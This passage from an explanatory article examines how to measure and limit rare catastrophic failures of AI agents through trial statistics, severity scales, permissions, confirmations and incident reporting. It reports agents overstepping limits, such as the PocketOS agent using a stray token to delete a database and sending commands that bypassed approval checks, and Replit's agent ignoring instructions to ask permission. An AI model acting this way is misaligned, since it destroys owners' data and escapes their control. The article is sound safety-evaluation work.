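| Average loss per run | $1 | $1 |
| Chance that 100 runs show no loss | 0.003% | 99% |
| Total loss over 10,000 runs | Usually $9,400 to $10,600 | $0 (37% chance), $10,000 (37%), or $20,000 or more (26%) |

A test of 100 runs will almost certainly expose the first agent's problem, but it will find nothing wrong with the second agent 99% of the time. It also can't measure the second agent's average correctly, because the result will be either $0 or at least $100 a run.

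The average is still the right measure for some owners. A bank that ran the second agent a million times a year would expect about 100 of the large losses, or $1 million in total, and could budget for them. But a single large loss might bankrupt a business with $5,000 in its account.

### Severity scales

Many harms have no obvious price, so testers often use a *severity scale*, which sorts failures into levels. Averaging the levels can again hide the worst failures. The scale behind the Princeton study's harm score counts the worst violation only four times as much as the mildest, so four small policy breaches would count as much as one destroyed database.

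It is more informative to count the failures at each severity level and set a separate limit for each. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that ties the permitted probability of a dangerous failure to its consequences.

The next table applies this idea to an imaginary office agent. The third column shows how many runs without such a failure would support each limit with 95% confidence, using the calculation behind the rule of three. The last column shows the cost of those runs at 32 cents each, roughly what Claude Opus 5's trials on ThinkingBox cost.

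| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user fixes it in minutes | 1 in 100 | 299 | $96 |
| Staff spend a day repairing it | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $9,600 |
| Customers lose money or service | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $960,000 |
| The company permanently loses its records | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $96 million |

The failures that matter most are therefore the most expensive to rule out.

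### The worst result in *n* trials

Testers can also report the worst result they saw. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one run loses no more than $x$, the probability that the worst of $n$ independent runs loses no more than $x$ is

$$P(\text{worst} \le x) = F(x)^n$$

Unless $F(x)$ is exactly 1, this probability shrinks as $n$ grows, so the worst result in a longer test tends to be worse. Suppose an agent loses at least $10 in one run in ten, at least $1,000 in one run in 1,000, and $100,000 in one run in 100,000. The table shows the chance that a test includes a loss of each size.

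| Number of runs | At least $10 | At least $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The agent is the same in every row, but the worst loss will typically be $10 in the shortest test, $1,000 in the next and $100,000 in the longest. Comparing the worst results of two agents is therefore fair only if both had the same number of runs. Otherwise, the agent with more runs will tend to look more dangerous.

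Later runs can also produce a worse result than any seen so far. If no two losses are equal, the worst of 200 runs is as likely to fall in the second hundred as in the first. A tester who doubles the number of runs therefore has an even chance of seeing a larger loss than any in the first half.

### What trials can't prove

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, though it formally excluded software faults. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But showing with 95% confidence that aircraft meet the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000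 years for one aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system is likely to keep working after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and an observer starts with no idea what the rate is. Treating all rates as equally likely beforehand, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

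The first factor in the integral is the chance of surviving $t$ hours at a given failure rate, and the rest measures how plausible that rate is after the test. When $t = t_0$, the result is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

An observer who already strongly believes the system is reliable can reach a more optimistic answer, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have more or less believed this before the test.

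In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how long testing would take. If a flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

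Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing such a system would take about 16 months. Office agents are closer to this case than flight controls are, because their owners can run thousands of trials at once without waiting for real customers. But each trial takes minutes and costs money, and the model may change before testing ends.

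The trials also have to resemble real use. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the database only because someone had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. A test system without such a token would not have revealed the problem, however many trials it ran.

Adding backup agents would make dangerous failures much rarer if the agents' mistakes were independent. Three agents that each made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 runs would then all make it together only once in a billion runs. But both papers argue that engineers can't assume independence, even when separate teams write the programs. An input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others.

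### Test-driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied similar calculations to self-driving cars. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

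Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A count of $x$ rare events has a standard error of about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the calculation because RAND and others used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the two figures above, because the first assumes no deaths and the second assumes 96, enough for the bell curve to work well. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. A fleet that size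 is possible, but its owners would already be using it on public roads, so the public would bear the risk while the company was still measuring it.

### Limiting the damage

Since trials can't show that a catastrophe is rare enough, owners also need measures that make it less harmful or stop it from happening.

**Limited permissions** have the most direct support. An agent can't delete a database with credentials that don't allow deletion, however badly it reasons. Suppose the agent that loses $10,000 once in 10,000 runs can spend no more than $500 per run. Its average loss falls from $1 to 5 cents at most, and its owner knows the worst loss per run without having to estimate how often it happens. (A daily limit is needed too, because the agent could lose $500 many times.)

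The limit has to cover everything the agent can reach. Crane never gave the agent the token, but the agent found it on his machine. Permissions also can't prevent mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do, such as refunding the wrong customer.

**Reversible actions** saved the data in both incidents. At PocketOS, recovery worked because Railway kept backups that the agent's command didn't destroy. The new 48-hour delay would probably have made recovery much easier, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The delay would help less with an error that nobody notices for a week. Restoring data also doesn't undo a missed car rental, an email or a leak of private information. Recovery can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one and destroyed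 its database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Confirmation before destructive steps works only if software enforces it. Lemkin's agent ignored written instructions to ask for permission. Abdelwahab explains in another post that Railway's website required an administrator to approve destructive changes, and also required a second login step if the customer had set one up. The agent at PocketOS didn't go through these checks because it sent its command directly instead of using the website. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

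The two incidents show what can happen without an enforced confirmation, but they don't show how many disasters a confirmation would prevent. Because of approval fatigue, an owner should probably reserve confirmations for the few actions that can't be undone.

Tests aimed at dangerous situations partly solve the problem of measuring rare failures. The probability of a disaster is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, multiplied by the probability that the agent then does the wrong thing. Suppose a login problem and a stray token occur together in one run in 10,000, and the agent then deletes something important 20% of the time. Ordinary testing would need about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, while testers who create the situation on purpose would need only 14.

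Such tests can also provide evidence that failures are rare. If an improved agent gets through 299 of these staged situations without a deletion, we can be 95% confident that it deletes something less than 1% of the time in them. If the situation occurs in only one in 10,000 runs in actual use, that puts the overall rate of this kind of disaster below one in a million. This method depends on someone thinking of the situation and estimating how common it is. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Railway does test its own agent on realistic cases, but the command had come from Cursor's agent.

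**Incident reporting** can reveal situations that testers didn't think of. Princeton University recommends a system modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports from the aviation industry. Princeton credits that system with "enormous safety gains" but gives no figures. For AI, the public AI Incident Database lists the Replit and PocketOS deletions. Both companies changed their products soon after their customers complained publicly, which suggests that reports can lead to fixes. But the PocketOS deletion happened even though the Replit case had already shown the danger of letting an agent reach production data.

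Incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the runs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker involved. That many cases in a million runs would make the agents dangerous, but in 100 billion runs such damage would be extremely rare. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

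### Who decides how bad a failure was?

Any severity score depends on someone's judgement, and in agent tests the judge is often another language model. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent rated its own deletion of the data 95 out of 100. The records were real, but heise describes the app as a demo, and Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who knew all this might reasonably have given it a much lower score.

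The score can also depend on when the judge gives it. On the first day, PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of bookings, but after the recovery, the main harm was the disruption to its customers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, still lists "significant data loss".

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring two different things. The agent's action was just as reckless whether or not Railway had another backup, so a test of the agent should score the harm the action could be expected to cause. An assessment of the whole system, including its backups, should score the harm that actually followed.

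Measurable criteria leave less room for judgement. Testers can record how much money a failure lost, how many hours a service was down, how many people the failure affected and how many records were permanently lost. They can also define the severity levels before the test and have two people score the same failures separately to see how often they agree.

Accurate judgement matters most for the worst result, since a single mistaken score can change it. A dangerous agent could look safe if the model scoring the runs misses one deleted database, and a safe agent could look dangerous if the model exaggerates a harmless error. People usually have time to read the few failures that the model rates as most severe, which would catch the exaggerations. To find the failures it missed, they also have to search the other runs, and a small random sample will probably miss a failure that happens once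 in 10,000 runs. An automatic alert for every deletion, large payment or change of permissions would be more likely to find it, and wouldn't require a model to judge how serious the action was.
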